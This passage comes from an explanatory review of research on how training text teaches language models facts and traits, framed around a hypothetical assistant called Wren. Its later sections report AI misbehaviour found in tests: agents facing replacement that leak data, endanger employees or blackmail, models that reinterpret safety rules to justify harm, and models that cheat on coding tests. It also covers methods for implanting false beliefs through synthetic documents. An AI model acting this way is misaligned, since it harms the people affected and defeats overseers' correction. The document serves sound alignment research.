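where Acc is the probe's accuracy. For example, if the probe found 80 per cent of employers from the biographies and 20 per cent from the questions, F would be 0.75. In the Llama model, F was high for every attribute after two-stage training and low after mixed training. For one attribute, 76 per cent of people had closely matching states after mixed training, against 20 per cent after two-stage training.

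The gradients also differed. In mixed training, the update that made a biography easier to predict pointed in a similar direction to the one that would have helped with an unseen question. Zhang and colleagues call the probe results causal evidence, which is a little strong, because this comparison measures the two states without changing either.

### Learning the questions first

Mixed training doesn't show whether questions help most before, during or after the documents. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared these orders using Wikipedia articles about events and works from 2023, which Llama-2 had mostly not seen. A language model wrote about five questions for each article. Llama-2 trained on 1,720 film articles with their questions, and on articles about another 256 films without their questions. It was then tested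 on the questions about those 256 films.

Perplexity is exp(L), where L is the average loss, so a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Llama-2 reached this on the articles, but its smaller version still answered fewer than a third of the questions. This result is called the "perplexity curse". The order of training made a large difference.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
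|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Jiang and colleagues call the questions-first approach pre-instruction-tuning. Training on questions alone barely helped the smaller model, which also needed the articles that answered them. Its best score, 48.1 per cent, came from training on the practice questions, then on those questions with their articles, and finally on the test articles.

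The team also varied the order within the practice stage. When the model trained on each question three times and then on its article three times, it later scored 38.2 per cent on the test films. With the article first, it scored 27.2 per cent, no better than with no practice. When the model instead cycled through all the material three times, the scores were closer, at 45.9 per cent with questions first and 43.2 per cent with articles first. The smaller gap makes sense because even if a question follows its article in the first pass, it comes before the article's second appearance.

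Jiang and colleagues think questions help because they are simple, while documents are cluttered. For example, the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in an article about *Oppenheimer* doesn't name the film, so the model has to work out what she edited. A model that has already learned to answer "who edited this film?" may pick out and store that fact more effectively. This is still a hypothesis, but the team ruled out some alternatives. It didn't help to mix the test articles into the question stage so that the model wouldn't forget them, to train on practice articles without questions, or to give more weight to the words in an article that answered its questions.

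The benefit also carried over to new subjects. After practice on articles about other topics, the 7B model scored 36.9 per cent on the film questions, compared with 23.6 per cent for the usual order. A similarly trained model that learned Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies answered 58.1 per cent of questions about them correctly, compared with 29.6 per cent without the practice. Wren's developer might therefore get some benefit from using practice material about other assistants before introducing the documents about Wren.

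### Other ways to order the material

There is some evidence that models need to learn how to retrieve facts before they can learn many of them. *How do language models learn facts?* trained small models from scratch on biographies and found three phases. A model first learned general statistics, such as how common each university is. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when the biographies covered more people.

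During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to names. The study tested this by restarting training with attention patterns taken from a model that had trained longer. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau entirely.

Including some people in the training data more often than others also shortened the plateau, presumably because the model could learn the retrieval method from fewer people. But it then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly and tended to overfit the common ones. Changing the mixture during training worked better than keeping it uneven throughout. A pretrained model already has ways of retrieving facts from names, so Wren's developer would probably gain less from such a schedule.

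One schedule in *From Amateur to Master* (2025) starts with textbooks, then moves to easy questions and finally to hard ones, much as people study. Jiang and colleagues' results are a reason to test this schedule against one that introduces some questions earlier.

### Study material that the model writes itself

Developers can have the model write the questions. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) had Qwen2.5 models generate their own training material from 75 invented news items. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a test question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The larger models could usually answer such questions with the news in the prompt, but did poorly after simple finetuning on it.

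The team call their remedy System-2 finetuning because the model works through the news before training on the results. They compared training on paraphrases, implications, and question-answer pairs. To make the pairs, the model wrote questions about the news, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in the prompt. It then trained on the pairs without the news.

Training on questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, it brought the larger models' scores close to those they got with the news in the prompt. In training runs on the 14-billion-weight model, implications also helped, but paraphrases were ineffective. All the tests were multiple-choice, so material in question form may have had an advantage.

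Where the news appeared also mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues put the news item before the question and answer in the same training example, the model learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing and explain that the model can predict the answer from the text just above. Lampinen and colleagues suggested the same explanation for rewordings that follow the original. A list of questions at the end of a persona document could have the same problem, so Wren's developer should put at least some of them in separate training examples.

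In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) gave the model more freedom. For each document, the model proposed study strategies, such as making a timeline, linking facts, inventing analogies or quizzing itself, then applied each one separately to produce training text. In one version, the prompt also described the coming test, and the model generated likely questions before choosing its strategies.

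The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of generated text. They tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on information from companies' financial reports.

| Training text | Wikipedia | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
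| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Describing the test helped with Wikipedia but hurt with finance, so varied study material seems to have mattered more than knowing how the facts would be used. Paraphrases and questions also stopped helping as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading kept improving.

Other results suggest that the question format alone isn't enough. Lee and colleagues rewrote their source material as textbooks, blogs or Stack Exchange posts and found that the three formats performed about equally. A mixture gave the highest log-probabilities for both facts and inferences. Questions may also teach more if each one covers several facts. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) therefore generates questions from whole documents, then uses them for reinforcement learning, where an occasional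 bad question should do less damage than in finetuning.

Lin and colleagues also found that adding more unrelated text can help. Study material for other Wikipedia articles at first made the model worse at the original questions. With a higher learning rate and much more ordinary pretraining text, the model regained its original accuracy, even though the relevant material had fallen to 2.5 per cent of the mixture. The number of training steps on that material stayed the same. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to mix text about Wren into a larger training run, although a persona document would make up far less than 2.5 per cent of pretraining.

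### Conversations in place of documents

An assistant answers users in conversations, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether conversations teach it a fact better than documents do. They generated chats between a user and an assistant that supported the false claims they wanted to teach. In one, a user asks for recommended reading for a baking course, and the assistant insists that professionals bake cakes at 450°F.

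Whether the chats worked as well as documents depended on which words the loss covered. With a mask mₜ that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest, the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

The loss mask mₜ is usually 1 for every token in a document, but in a chat developers normally set it to 0 for the user's words, so that they serve as context but the model isn't trained to produce them. Training on chats with this mask produced weaker belief in the false claims than training on documents did. When the loss covered both speakers' words, the chats worked as well as the documents.

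The cause isn't clear. Training on the user's words as well gives the model more text to learn from. Contextual shadowing may also contribute, because the assistant's repetition of the false temperature is easy to predict once the user has mentioned it. But the user never mentions 450°F in the baking-course chat, so shadowing can't be the whole explanation.

A developer can avoid the problem by putting the important content in the assistant's turn. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) does this by turning each document into an instruction whose target reply is the document's text. For Wren, however, such replies would still describe candour rather than demonstrate it.

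### Which orders have been tried for traits

The order experiments tested models on facts, and none of them directly compared orders for a character trait.

| Order | Results with facts | Evidence for traits |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then questions or examples | 9.7% with single biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li); 30.3% with film articles (Jiang and colleagues) | Developers use this order, but haven't isolated its effect |
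| Questions or examples first | Up to 48.1% with film articles (Jiang and colleagues) | No direct comparison |
| Mixed together | 86.6% with single biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li); 39.4% with film articles (Jiang and colleagues) | Demonstrations of other chatbots helped GPT-3 follow descriptions, but only in a mixture |

(The percentages for GPT-2-sized models and Llama-2 7B are not comparable with each other, only within each study.)

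The nearest evidence for traits comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which varied the contents of its documents. By default, these documents include many examples of models following a set of rules called the Charter. For two of the rules, the team replaced the examples with the same amount of descriptive text. The benefit of midtraining for those rules shrank by a reported factor of 0.73 for a GLM model and 0.35 for a Gemma model. Examples inside the documents therefore seem to account for some of the benefit that developers might credit to the descriptions.

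It also isn't obvious what counts as a practice question for a trait. Questions about what Wren does when it is unsure would only give the model practice in reporting the trait, so the material should probably also include questions like the one about the chapel bell. These could feature other invented assistants, with documents that describe their habits and conversations that show them. The developer could then add documents about Wren, without any conversations, and see whether the model behaves as those documents describe.

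To compare orders fairly, the developer would train separate copies of the model on the same text about these assistants, with the conversations before the documents, after them or mixed in. A model that trains on the documents last may stop answering in the right format. Jiang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained Llama-2 on articles alone, and they added 64 question-and-answer pairs to prevent it. Wren's developer could add a few ordinary conversations for the same purpose, but should choose ones where nobody has any reason to admit doubt.

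## How model size changes the number of exposures needed

Wren's developer would probably test the training text on a small model, because that's cheaper, before using it on a much larger one. The larger model may need fewer documents, but this depends on what the developer wants it to do. A model may need more exposures to answer reworded questions about Wren's sentence than to recite it, and still more to act on it. Increasing the model's size won't necessarily reduce all three numbers by the same amount.

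### Larger models recite sooner

The evidence is clearest for recitation. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on repeated passes through 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured the share of positions at which the model's likeliest next token was the correct one:

M = correct next tokens / all tokens

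They compared T(N, τ), the number of passes a model with N weights needed before M reached a threshold τ. Larger models needed fewer passes when τ was 0.9, but all the models needed about the same number when τ was 0.4, presumably because a lot of ordinary text is easy to predict without memorizing it.

Larger models memorized more of the text before their predictions on unseen text began to get worse, so they weren't just overfitting sooner. They also forgot less afterwards. Differences in learning rate didn't explain the advantage, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

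Tirumala and colleagues found that a model with 355 million weights memorized nouns and numbers fastest, well ahead of verbs and adjectives. Most experiments on exposures use names, dates and employers, while a persona document relies heavily on verbs and adjectives, so those experiments may slightly underestimate the number of exposures needed for Wren.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used a stricter test. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of successes by 19 percentage points. The version with 1.3 billion weights succeeded on about 40 per cent of the passages, compared with 6 per cent for a GPT-2 model of similar size that had trained on different data, so most of these successes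 came from memorization. (The sample deliberately included many passages with duplicates, so 40 per cent is far above the rate for ordinary training text.)

The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in training, and the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose with the length of the prompt. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450. So even a single model has no fixed number of exposures after which it can recite a text.

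Both studies are from 2022, and their models are small by current standards. *FictionalQA* reports that later work has also consistently found that larger models memorize more and can do so after fewer repetitions.

### Storage space is not the problem

A small model might also need more exposures because it has less room. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, using models with 1 million to 500 million weights and up to 20 million invented people. They estimated the knowledge in a model, in bits, as

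N log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂))

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on names and attributes, and the estimate falls as these losses rise. One person's attributes amount to about 47.6 bits.

The best models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. Storing a billion bits would therefore take roughly a billion weights with 100 exposures per fact, or half a billion weights with 1,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the smaller model would need about five times as much compute.

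This trade-off applies to models that are nearly full, and a persona document won't fill one. Suppose a document has 80,000 tokens and each takes 17 bits, enough to pick any token from a vocabulary of about 131,000. The document then takes about 1.4 million bits, or about 0.01% of what a model with 7 billion weights could hold at 2 bits per weight.

Limited capacity doesn't explain the failures in the original biography experiments either. By the formula above, the facts about 100,000 people amount to about 5.8 million bits, and the model had 124 million weights. In the follow-up, models trained on a single fixed biography per person still stored facts efficiently, at almost 2 bits per weight, even though models trained that way can answer almost no questions about those facts.

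When Meta's LLaMA 2 wrote 40 versions of each biography, models trained on them stored nearly the same amount of knowledge per weight as models trained on template-based biographies. A developer therefore doesn't need a larger model to add more wordings of the same facts.

When unrelated, low-value "junk" text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, 3 at 300, and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A number of exposures that works when finetuning on persona documents alone may therefore be too low when the same documents are a small part of pretraining.

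### Exposures needed to answer questions

Recent work on recall has mostly moved away from looking for a single threshold. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may guess an answer or infer it from related facts, so it is often unclear when the model learned the fact. The study instead plots recall against the number of times the fact appeared. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents about particular facts. Adding relevant documents consistently made learning more likely but didn't guarantee it, and removing them didn't always prevent it.

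*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts they saw eight times or fewer in ordinary text, and that recall mostly improved between about 10 and 100 exposures. Two models of the same size can also need different numbers of exposures if they are trained at different numerical precision. The study mainly compares training with four-bit numbers, which saves computation, to training with the usual 16 bits. When both models were tested at 16 bits, the four-bit model needed about 1.2 times as many exposures for synthetic facts and 1.1 times as many for facts in ordinary text, although the second difference was within the margin of error.

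The same experiment shows that average loss can hide differences in how well models learn rare facts. On the synthetic data, the two models' average losses on the facts differed by only 0.04, because half of the tokens measured belonged to facts that both models had seen 256 times and learned well. For facts seen one to four times, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.85. A few documents about Wren in a large training run would be like those rare facts, so the average loss would be almost useless for telling whether the model had learned them.

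### Trading size for repetition or variety

Testing whether a larger model needs fewer paraphrases requires varying both model size and the number of paraphrases. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) comes close, although its task is to produce the address of a web page that answers a search query. It trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on pairs of queries and addresses, showing each pair twice, and also trained the smallest model with up to 16 exposures per pair.

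After 16 exposures, the smallest model ranked the right page first for 67.4 per cent of the queries in its training data. The largest model reached 64.3 per cent after two exposures, but used about four times as much computation. More exposures made up for the small model's size here, probably because it had plenty of unused capacity. After two exposures, it had stored only 0.19 bits per weight.

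The study gave each page 16 exposures in one of two ways, either repeating two queries eight times each or using 16 different queries once each. Only the 16 different queries improved the model's answers to queries it hadn't seen. Larger models also did better on new queries, reaching 22.1 per cent at 14 billion weights with only two exposures to each pair. The study didn't test every model size with every level of variety, so its results don't show how far size and variety can replace each other.

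Lee and colleagues used text closer to ordinary description in their experiments, and found that paraphrases helped the larger models but slightly harmed the smallest. If that pattern is general, larger models benefit more from paraphrases, but they don't necessarily need fewer of them.

### Acting on descriptions

The experiment with made-up chatbots is the best test of how size affects a model's ability to act on descriptions, because Berglund and colleagues trained six models on the same rewordings and demonstrations. With enough text, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions almost perfectly, so size mattered mainly for acting on them. The table gives the scores for this with and without Quokka, the chatbot that only had to repeat a phrase.

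| Model | All seven chatbots | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (the smallest) | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion weights) | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 37% | 25% |
| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 11% |

(The last column and the LLaMA averages are calculated from rounded scores for each task, so they are approximate.)

Berglund and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at acting on descriptions in both families. The GPT-3 results support this even without Quokka. The LLaMA results in this table don't, because the larger model's small advantage came entirely from Quokka's phrase. The two LLaMA models are also too close in size to show much of a trend.

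There is a more serious difficulty, which is that the smaller models were also worse at the tasks themselves. Suppose a model can do a share c of the tasks with the description in its prompt, and still does a fraction r of those after only training on the description. Its score after training is then

s = c × r

If a small model has c = 0.2 and a large one has c = 0.8, and r is 0.5 for both, their scores will be 10 and 40 per cent. The large model scores four times as high, but it is no better at using what it learned in training.

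Berglund and colleagues estimated each model's skill at the tasks by putting the task description in the prompt, after some worked examples of following other instructions. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights, the gap grew between this prompted score and the score after training on the descriptions, but their ratio showed no consistent trend. Greater skill at the tasks could therefore account for much of the improvement with size.

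The team repeated the experiment with ten other tasks, chosen partly because Curie could do them when the description was in the prompt. Scores again rose with model size, so the pattern is less likely to depend on one unusual set of chatbots. But Davinci may still have been better than Curie at the tasks themselves.

Berglund and colleagues also report that larger models needed less training text to recall descriptions and to act on them. The table can't show how much less, because every model in it was trained on the same number of wordings.

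### How many documents it took to implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim, then tested whether each copy treated the claim as true. At about 500 tokens per document, these sets contained roughly 250,000, 1 million, 5 million and 20 million tokens.

Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the model usually supported the more plausible claims, such as subtle technical errors and false versions of past events, in both open-ended answers and multiple-choice questions. More documents strengthened belief in obvious falsehoods and raised scores on the harder test of comparing full accounts of the true and false versions.

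The experiment tested only four amounts, so belief could have first appeared anywhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If the model saw each document once, as in the team's main runs, training on 10,000 documents also took five times as many steps as training on 2,000. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set worked about as well, so the range probably reflects the total amount of training more than the number of different documents.

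### Why other models may need a different number

The training method matters too. Slocum and colleagues didn't adjust all of Llama's weights. They used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, determines how complicated a change it can make. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about a million trainable numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 16,384.

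The team normally used a rank-64 adapter. With a rank-1 adapter on the same model, one pass through the same 40,000 documents produced much weaker belief, but ten passes made it strong again. A developer who changes the adapter rank, or trains all the weights, can't assume that 10,000 documents will have the same effect.

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Belief in the claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. Size made little difference on open-ended questions because most models scored near the maximum, so those scores can't show whether smaller models would have needed more text to do as well.

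OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models showed the same trend, with the strongest belief in the largest model. The team trained these models on conversations because OpenAI didn't offer training on plain documents, so the results aren't directly comparable with Llama's. The team had also refined its method on Llama 70B, which may be partly why it worked so well on that model. The dose experiment varied the number of documents for only one model, and the size experiment compared different models without varying the number of documents, so neither gives a formula for how many documents a model of a given size needs.

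### Choosing an amount for a frontier model

A frontier model will probably memorize a persona document after fewer exposures than a small model would. Once a model predicts Wren's sentence almost perfectly, it learns little from further copies, and a larger model reaches that point sooner. If anything, this is a reason to vary the text earlier when training a larger model.

It is much harder to predict how many documents a frontier model would need before it acted on a description. The chatbot results come from models released years ago, and the Llama results concern belief in facts rather than behavior. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is only a sensible starting point for testing.

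Wren's developer could train two or three sizes from the same model family on 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 documents, keeping the mixture of other text and the adapter rank constant. The developer would then ask each model to recite the sentence, answer reworded questions about it, and answer the question about the chapel bell. Testing an untrained copy with the sentence in its prompt would show how much of any improvement came from better judgement about what the model knows.

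Using the largest amount without running these tests would be a mistake. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, cutting the documents from 40,000 to 8,000 weakened the model's belief in the claim, but it also greatly reduced how often the model brought up the claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on too many documents about Wren's candour might tell users how candid it is when they asked only for the library's opening hours.

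## What happens when the text describes the assistant itself

Almost all the evidence so far concerns facts, such as oven temperatures and people's employers, but Wren's developer wants to teach a trait. In 2026, three teams trained models on documents about how an AI behaves or should behave, then tested the models' behavior. Li and colleagues got large improvements, and Google DeepMind got improvements after many failed attempts. OpenAI found clear effects only on questions that closely resembled its documents.

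### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues train a model on documents about a spec before training it on example conversations, a method they call model spec midtraining. Their simplest experiment uses the ambiguous preference for cream cheese over Brie. They wrote two specs, one explaining the preference as a taste for affordable things and the other as a taste for American things. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

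The two copies then differed on subjects that the conversations did not cover. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must have caused these differences, because everything else was the same.

But the documents could have worked in two ways. They might have changed what the model learned from the conversations, as the team intended, or they might simply have made it more pro-American by themselves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reran the experiment on six models to separate these effects. If T is how often a model shows the value, the extra effect of combining documents and conversations is

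I = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose Wren admits doubt in 20 per cent of test replies without training, 40 per cent after training on documents, 50 per cent after training on conversations and 90 per cent after training on both. Adding the 20-point gain from documents and the 30-point gain from conversations to the starting rate gives only 70 per cent, so I = 20 points. These are the values for the cheese experiment, in percentage points.

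| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, and Gemma's 4.3 is only just distinguishable from zero. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the documents about American values worked better without the cheese conversations. The rerun trained each version only once and used some reconstructed data and scoring, so it isn't an exact replication. Still, a developer shouldn't count on documents to determine what a model concludes from ambiguous examples.

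### From single replies to an email agent

The results on harmful behaviour are stronger. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent and reads that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools, so they did not resemble the tests.

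| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then those conversations | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of harmful action. Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combination. This is clearly true of Qwen2.5 but less so of Qwen3, where conversations alone reached 14 per cent. When *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* retested the released models, the gap for Qwen3 was even smaller, with 14.0 per cent for conversations alone and 10.7 per cent for the combination. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5 were 47.9 and 3.3 per cent, so the evidence for adding documents comes mostly from that model.

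The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many if the conversations had no written reasoning, and a tenth as many if they did. At the largest amounts, conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3's harmful actions almost to zero with or without the documents, so the test can't detect any further difference. Li and colleagues ran each amount only once. They also accept that the benefit might not last under heavy reasoning-based training.

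Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens, about twice the largest amount that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false claim. Because Li and colleagues tested only that amount in this experiment, their results don't show how much text it takes to teach a trait. Their summary of the work also doesn't compare varied documents with paraphrases. The method worked with diverse documents, but 41 million tokens of paraphrased spec might have worked too.

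The order of training affects how far these results apply to a new assistant. The cheese models were trained on the documents before any chat training, so they learned about Llama before they learned that they were Llama. For the email tests, Li and colleagues say they started from finished chat models to find out whether the method helps models already in use. Qwen had therefore learned its own name and how to hold a conversation before it was trained on any text about its spec.

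### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only states the rules, the second explains the values behind each one, and the third breaks each rule into many subrules and is about as long as the second. With equal amounts of training text, both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the first.

The team found a clearer difference in the models' written reasoning. A model trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The team calls this policy misuse. In Qwen2.5, it happened 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. The figures for Qwen3 were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

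Wren's one-sentence rule is easy to misuse in the same way. A model could reason that it isn't really unsure about the chapel bell, since most village bells date from the nineteenth century, or that a warning would only worry the user. Both excuses are harder to justify if the documents explain that people plan trips to the archive around Wren's dates.

This comparison is the closest the three studies come to testing variety. For the same amount of text, richer content did better than more documents about the same bare rules. That fits the results on facts, where added content seemed to explain much of the benefit of varied documents. But Li and colleagues changed what the spec contained, so the comparison can't show whether new settings and document types help by themselves.

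### Stating a trait before showing it

Google DeepMind's study measured what a model could state about its traits separately from how it behaved. The researchers started with a short list of good traits and generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a Gemini that had them. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on these documents, then finetuned it on conversations that showed the traits.

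To test what the model could state, the researchers asked abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and had a grader score each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the list. They designed the behavioural tests to differ from the example conversations, which were single exchanges about difficult personal decisions. In one test, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing the client, pressed it to endorse escalating delusions. In another, an auditor model had five turns to provoke Gemini into violating a particular trait, and could change tactics as it went. The other two tests gave Gemini tools and a reason to misuse them.

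Training on documents made the model much better at stating the traits than training on conversations alone did. But the early versions that could state the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the later versions, training on conversations improved results on all four behavioural tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. Using both often worked better than using either alone.

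The team worked for many weeks before getting a positive result. Training on the documents often damaged the model's general abilities, which made the tests harder to interpret, because a model might avoid misusing its tools only because it could no longer use them. Starting from a checkpoint with no chat training seemed to help, as did filtering out repeated patterns and planning each document in detail. The team also suspects that a bare list of traits is a poor source, since the generator forces each trait into situations where it doesn't belong. Their most successful traits document explained how to weigh one trait against another and when to set one aside. They didn't test these changes separately, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

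*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found a much larger gap between stating and showing. In its invented world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a Charter that favours qualified crews who have had the least work, regardless of cost. A model first read documents about clerks who follow the Charter, then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The test used voyages where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew.

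| Documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% |

Training on 164 opposing examples removed most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. The two models trained on the Charter still scored about the same on a quiz about its rules. Both listed the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and both said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. The model with the opposing examples also became more sensitive to price, choosing the Charter's crew less often as the extra cost rose.

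Old customer-service transcripts are the obvious danger for Wren's developer. Training on a few hundred in which an assistant confidently guesses could undo what Wren learned from the documents, while leaving it able to explain with apparent sincerity why candour matters. The developer should ask Wren about the chapel bell as well as about candour, including when admitting doubt has a downside, such as when a user is impatient for a date.

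The email-agent results were less fragile, but when 2 per cent of the conversations went against the spec, harmful actions by Qwen2.5 still rose from 6 to 31 per cent. The figure was 65 per cent for a model that hadn't read the documents. With 20 per cent opposing conversations, the benefit over the original model was gone. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* points out that the curve starts at about 50 per cent, which doesn't match the 5 per cent in their main result.

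### How much text the Charter needed

The same experiments varied the number of document tokens. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B when all the examples fitted both motives. The counts include four passes through each set, so 50 million tokens means 12.5 million tokens of unique text.

| Tokens of documents | Charter choices | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 21% |
| 5 million | 39% | 29% |
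| 19 million | 49% | 18% |
| 50 million | 65% | 22% |

More text clearly helped this model, but not the larger GLM model, which scored 90 per cent at 190 million tokens and 89 per cent at a billion. The extra text also did little to protect the GLM model from opposing examples, as Charter choices in that condition rose only from 13 to 17 per cent. A lack of variety doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the team had planned the documents across 68 types and 36 settings.

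### Stories about other AIs

OpenAI's study grew out of an earlier one with much more encouraging results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because so much writing about AI describes it behaving badly. They wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a dilemma and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

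The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles. In each document, an AI faces a similar dilemma, makes the good choice and rejects the alternative for stated reasons. The documents include news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots. In a second set, the AIs make the bad choice. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The researchers then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the generated documents making up about 1 per cent of the text. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option.

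| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorized answers to particular dilemmas. The improvement also lasted through chat finetuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model picked the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the stories only at the end of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2 against 13.2 per cent after post-training) and used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

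But every question offered two written options, one designed to look like a grab for power or survival, so a model could do well by learning which option the AI in such a story tends to choose. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests with tools, and that they didn't try the reasoning-focused training now standard.

OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good stories, about 340 million tokens, and another copy on the same number of bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

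On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found and the scores were much better overall. The two copies trained on stories did about equally well on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy trained on good stories blackmailed less, but the one trained on bad stories scored better on concern for human well-being. On tests with tools, including coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

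Oddly, models trained on either kind of story had chat scores at least as high as models trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that training on text about any sort of AI misbehaviour makes the misbehaviour more salient to the model, so later training can discourage it more efficiently. Tice and colleagues saw something similar. After post-training, their model trained on text about badly behaved AIs picked fewer bad options than the one trained on no stories. If this explanation is right, the subject of the stories may matter more than how they end in situations far from the original dilemmas. These results are not enough reason to train Wren on stories about assistants that bluff.

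### Why the results might differ

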